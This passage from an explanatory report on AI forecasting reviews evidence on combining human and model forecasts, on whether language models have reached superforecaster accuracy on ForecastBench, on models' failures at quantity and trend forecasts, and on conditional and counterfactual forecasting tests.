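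Tiwari and colleagues also found that showing the models the existing forecast first roughly halved the possible gain from combining it with the models' own forecasts. Similarly, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 revised their forecasts after seeing the human median, the results were less accurate than a plain average of their original forecasts and that median.

Two other studies found that pooling forecasts improved accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than market prices, but combining its forecasts with those prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, had people and models predict the results of neuroscience studies. Combining their judgements, weighted by confidence, was more accurate than using the models alone,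 even where the people were less accurate than the models.

In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people trade alongside computer agents, which were not language models, on whether published findings would replicate. Markets with both people and agents matched or beat the agents alone in most fields, but not in marketing or education. In the venture tournament in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, combining the best human expert with the best model did not beat that model alone.

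Schoenegger and colleagues expected any advantage from pairing a person with a model to be temporary, as it was in chess. By their account, people were much stronger than computers until 1994, could still improve a computer's play for the next ten years, and were much weaker after that. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, which leaves less room for an ordinary user to improve their forecasts.

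Skilled forecasters might still have something to add. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues for combining superforecasters with AI in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that professional forecasters already use language models, and cites the 24–28% gain as a reason to expect the human benchmark to rise. That gain was measured among online recruits, relative to users of a weaker model, so it is a poor guide to how much professionals would benefit.

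## Do language models now match superforecasters, and where do they fail?

The evidence that AI has caught up with superforecasters comes mainly from ForecastBench. Every two weeks, FRI releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are market questions, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates by filling in templates with regularly published data. In September 2025, one market question was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, and one dataset question was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The two halves count equally towards a forecaster's overall score.

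The human scores date from July 2024, when Karger and colleagues gave 39 superforecasters nine days to work on 200 questions. Each person started with 20. Every question received at least three forecasts, and about eight on average. FRI scored the median forecast for each question.

Those superforecasters have not taken part since, so today's AI systems answer different questions. To compare them, FRI adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. For a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 60% and the event happened, the price scores 0.16. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09, or −0.07 after the adjustment. On an easier question, where the price was 95% and the event happened, a forecast of 90% has a better raw score (0.01) but a worse adjusted score (+0.0075).

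Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from how well different forecasters did on them. The comparison with people therefore depends on a series of older models that answered overlapping sets of questions.

### From a clear gap to likely parity

In 2024, the superforecasters scored 0.096, members of the public 0.121 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. Claude had seen the market prices, and the best model without them scored 0.136.

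By October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101 (lower is better), according to Bastani and colleagues. The public had dropped to 22nd place. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

FRI also let outside teams enter systems with search, extra training or any other aid. Early in 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reported a gap of 0.017, with two outside systems tied for second place. One, a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20, searched the web and averaged eight of its own forecasts. The other, from the company Cassi AI, split each question into smaller ones, searched for news on them and pooled forecasts from several models.

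In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The one-sided p-value for the difference was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These results do not prove equality, because a small real difference could easily produce them. FRI acknowledged that the confidence intervals were wide and said the results fitted parity better than AI superiority.

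Cassi's system also became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. FRI considers these the better test of human-like skill because many concern one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up figures and working out base rates.

AI's lead over superforecasters on market questions is small. FRI now publishes scores on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of FRI's public data, reports that on 11 August 2026 Cassi's system had a score of 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system.

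The superforecasters' forecasts did not change between those dates. Their published score fell because it depends partly on the average difficulty of all market questions, which rose. Dominus calculates that they beat the market price by 0.017 Brier points and that Cassi's system beat it by 0.022. The superforecasters' figure comes from only 57 resolved questions, so a difference of 0.005 is weak evidence of who is better.

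FRI promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, which would replace the old baseline. It had apparently published no results by early December.

### Is the comparison fair?

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, objected to the July announcement. Its *Not So Fast* describes the human baseline as a snapshot of people "working largely alone". FRI accepts that its statistical method for comparing later results with those from 2024 becomes less reliable with time. But "working largely alone" is only partly right, because about halfway through the nine days Karger's team let the superforecasters see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question.

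The superforecasters in ForecastBench could not update their forecasts in later weeks, and Good Judgment says it normally assigns at least 16 people to a question. ForecastBench therefore compares AI with a small group of superforecasters working for a short time, which is probably not the best they can do.

Another objection is that, with enough attempts, an AI system could pass the human score by chance. Good Judgment quotes a participant in an FRI survey who expected this to happen eventually. By August, 527 entries had at least 50 resolved market questions each. Early rankings also fluctuate. In March, four DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on FRI's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, but by mid-April only one still was.

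Good Judgment's most serious complaint is that models copy market prices. FRI puts these prices in the prompts on its main leaderboard, and Bastani's team found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. On 26 of 122 questions, GPT-4.5 gave the exact price. Cassi's system also uses prices: when its forecast differs greatly from the market's, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved an earlier version's score by nearly 0.01, which is large compared with the 0.017 gap to the superforecasters.

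But the superforecasters had the market prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". Dominus calculated that a forecaster who copied every price in the prompt would have scored 70.9 on market questions in August. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher. FRI's own basic models typically scored 68.1 with the prices and 51.5 without them, barely above the score of 50 for answering 50% to every question.

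Copying alone can't explain Cassi's score of 76.6, but some of it may be luck. After Dominus corrected for testing 527 entries, none demonstrably beat the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus treats Cassi's system as a special case because FRI had already named it. That reason is weak, because FRI named it for doing well on many of the same questions.

Good Judgment also points out that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, need little political judgement. It prefers a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only equalled the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is a cut in September 2025, to which they gave a probability of 100% while the market was in the low 90s. Correctly forecasting 100% instead of a figure in the low 90s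 improves a Brier score by only about 0.005.

A contest on Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson reports that in summer 2026 the team of ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

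This matches ForecastBench's finding that the best AI systems are now close to skilled people on yes-or-no questions. Some forecasters have changed their minds too. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now judges them close to human performance, though he has since begun working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

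### When more capable models forecast worse

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models do worse on some forecasts of quantities. A hospital planning for an epidemic, for example, needs an estimate of how many patients to expect, which a yes-or-no forecast doesn't provide. The three FRI researchers tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by an index that combines standard AI tests. The results may not hold for the newer models available by the end of 2026.

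The first test used Freeciv, the strategy game in ForecastBench-Sim, with computer players running the civilisations. Each model read a report on a game at turn 60, then gave five quantiles for outcomes such as a civilisation's treasury or territory 30 to 210 turns later. The team scored these forecasts by CRPS, which accounts for the whole range of possible values.

They then calculated the rank correlation between models' capability and accuracy, which would be +1 if a more capable model always forecast better and −1 if it always forecast worse. It was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead, though the second figure is imprecise (95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02). On yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models tended to do better (+0.45).

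The problem is in the models' upper estimates. When a quantity's growth accelerates, more capable models recognise the pattern and raise the top of their range to follow it, but not the bottom. Then a war or another shock ends the growth. In 91% of the games, treasuries ended more than 40% below their peak.

Suppose a treasury holds 500 gold and has been doubling regularly. One model gives a 10% chance of more than 2,000 gold, and another gives a 10% chance of more than 20,000. If the treasury ends at 400, CRPS penalises the second model far more. But the two may score the same on a yes-or-no question about whether the treasury will exceed 500, since both could answer 80%. Merrill and colleagues tested this by converting the quantile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts. On the four quantities most prone to decline, the correlation changed from −0.50 to +0.50.

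A high upper estimate is not necessarily a mistake. The cautious model would have missed badly if growth had continued, so the evidence depends on how often growth fails to continue in the cases tested.

To find out what caused the effect, the team simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public health measure brought them down. The team gave the models 60 unlabelled numbers from the rising phase. More capable models again did worse, but they did better when growth was linear before a similar fall. This suggests that a sudden fall did not cause the problem without accelerating growth before it.

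| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Linear growth, then a fall | +0.61 |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Modern US influenza | +0.14 (not significant) |

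The team chose the Covid, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth trends had broken, so models with higher upper estimates were likely to score worse. The measles data are better evidence because the team didn't select the severe outbreaks. They cover 1,339 outbreak seasons in US states and territories from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine. Even so, every season eventually peaks, and the models saw only 12 weeks of unlabelled numbers from the early rise. A forecaster who didn't know that the numbers were disease cases had little reason to expect a fall.

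Influenza showed no such reversal, which the team attributes to less explosive growth. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because a test with 27 models could miss a moderate effect. A second test, on historical influenza epidemics, included only seven models.

Telling the models what the data represented helped in some cases. Stating that the series tracked a communicable disease moved the 20-week measles correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models in that comparison. Naming the country and start date changed the Covid correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, and naming the city removed the effect for house prices. In the Covid and house-price cases, the models may have reproduced memorized outcomes, since their training data covers both the pandemic and the housing crash.

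Naming the domain made no difference on hyperinflation, even though models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct checks. When forecasting late-1980s Brazilian prices, Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

Model size and instruction training both seem to contribute to these failures. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the larger model made worse long-range forecasts of the simulated epidemics than the smaller one, and the versions trained to follow instructions did worse than the versions without that training.

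In the epidemic and real-world tests, the team kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so a system that reasons at length and searches for information might avoid some of these errors. But in the strategy game, the effect was stronger among models with reasoning switched on (−0.56). The study has no human comparison, so it does not show that superforecasters would do better. FRI's only human test on the game had ten participants, whose pooled forecast was no better than giving every possible answer equal probability.

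ForecastBench can't detect this weakness, because all its questions are yes-or-no. FRI planned to add questions that ask for quantiles in fall 2026.

### What if we act?

People who make decisions often want to know how an action would change the outcome. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, which is not quite the same thing. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a bad economy that helps the Democrats win an election and persists afterward. The correct answer to "If the Democrats win, will the economy be bad?" is then yes, even if their victory has no effect on the economy.

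Measuring the effect of a Democratic victory would require observing the same year with and without it, but only one of these happens. If the Democrats lose, even the forecast conditional on their victory has no outcome to score it against.

In a computer game, researchers can observe what happens both with and without a change. Lee and colleagues copied a saved Freeciv game, changed one thing and let the game run on. In one version they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. They asked models for forecasts both with and without telling them about the change, then scored both forecasts against what happened in the altered game.

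All nine models in the main comparison forecast better on average when they knew of the change, with gains of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. The team describes these trials as demonstrations. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 forecast much worse when the question included the switch to a republic. Its Brier score was 0.360, compared with 0.169 at baseline and 0.165 with a meaningless condition. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that Opus 4.5 responded to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". But its forecasts with the switch were worse than always saying 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

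A single rerun also can't separate the effect of a change from chance, because reloading or editing a game can alter its later random events. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a later benchmark, is therefore designed to include reruns of the unedited game and placebo edits that should make almost no difference.

FRI's evidence from real events is older. In 2024, Karger's team asked models for the probabilities of pairs of events, such as a stock market record and a recession. These probabilities depend on how the two events are related. The best model scored 0.130 and the superforecasters scored 0.076, where lower scores are better. The superforecasters did better even though the team calculated their scores by multiplying their forecasts for each event, as if the events were unrelated.

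Alexander, who spoke to people at FRI, reports that the institute tested models on conditional questions around November 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions but would improve gradually, and they expected results from a new benchmark within a few months.
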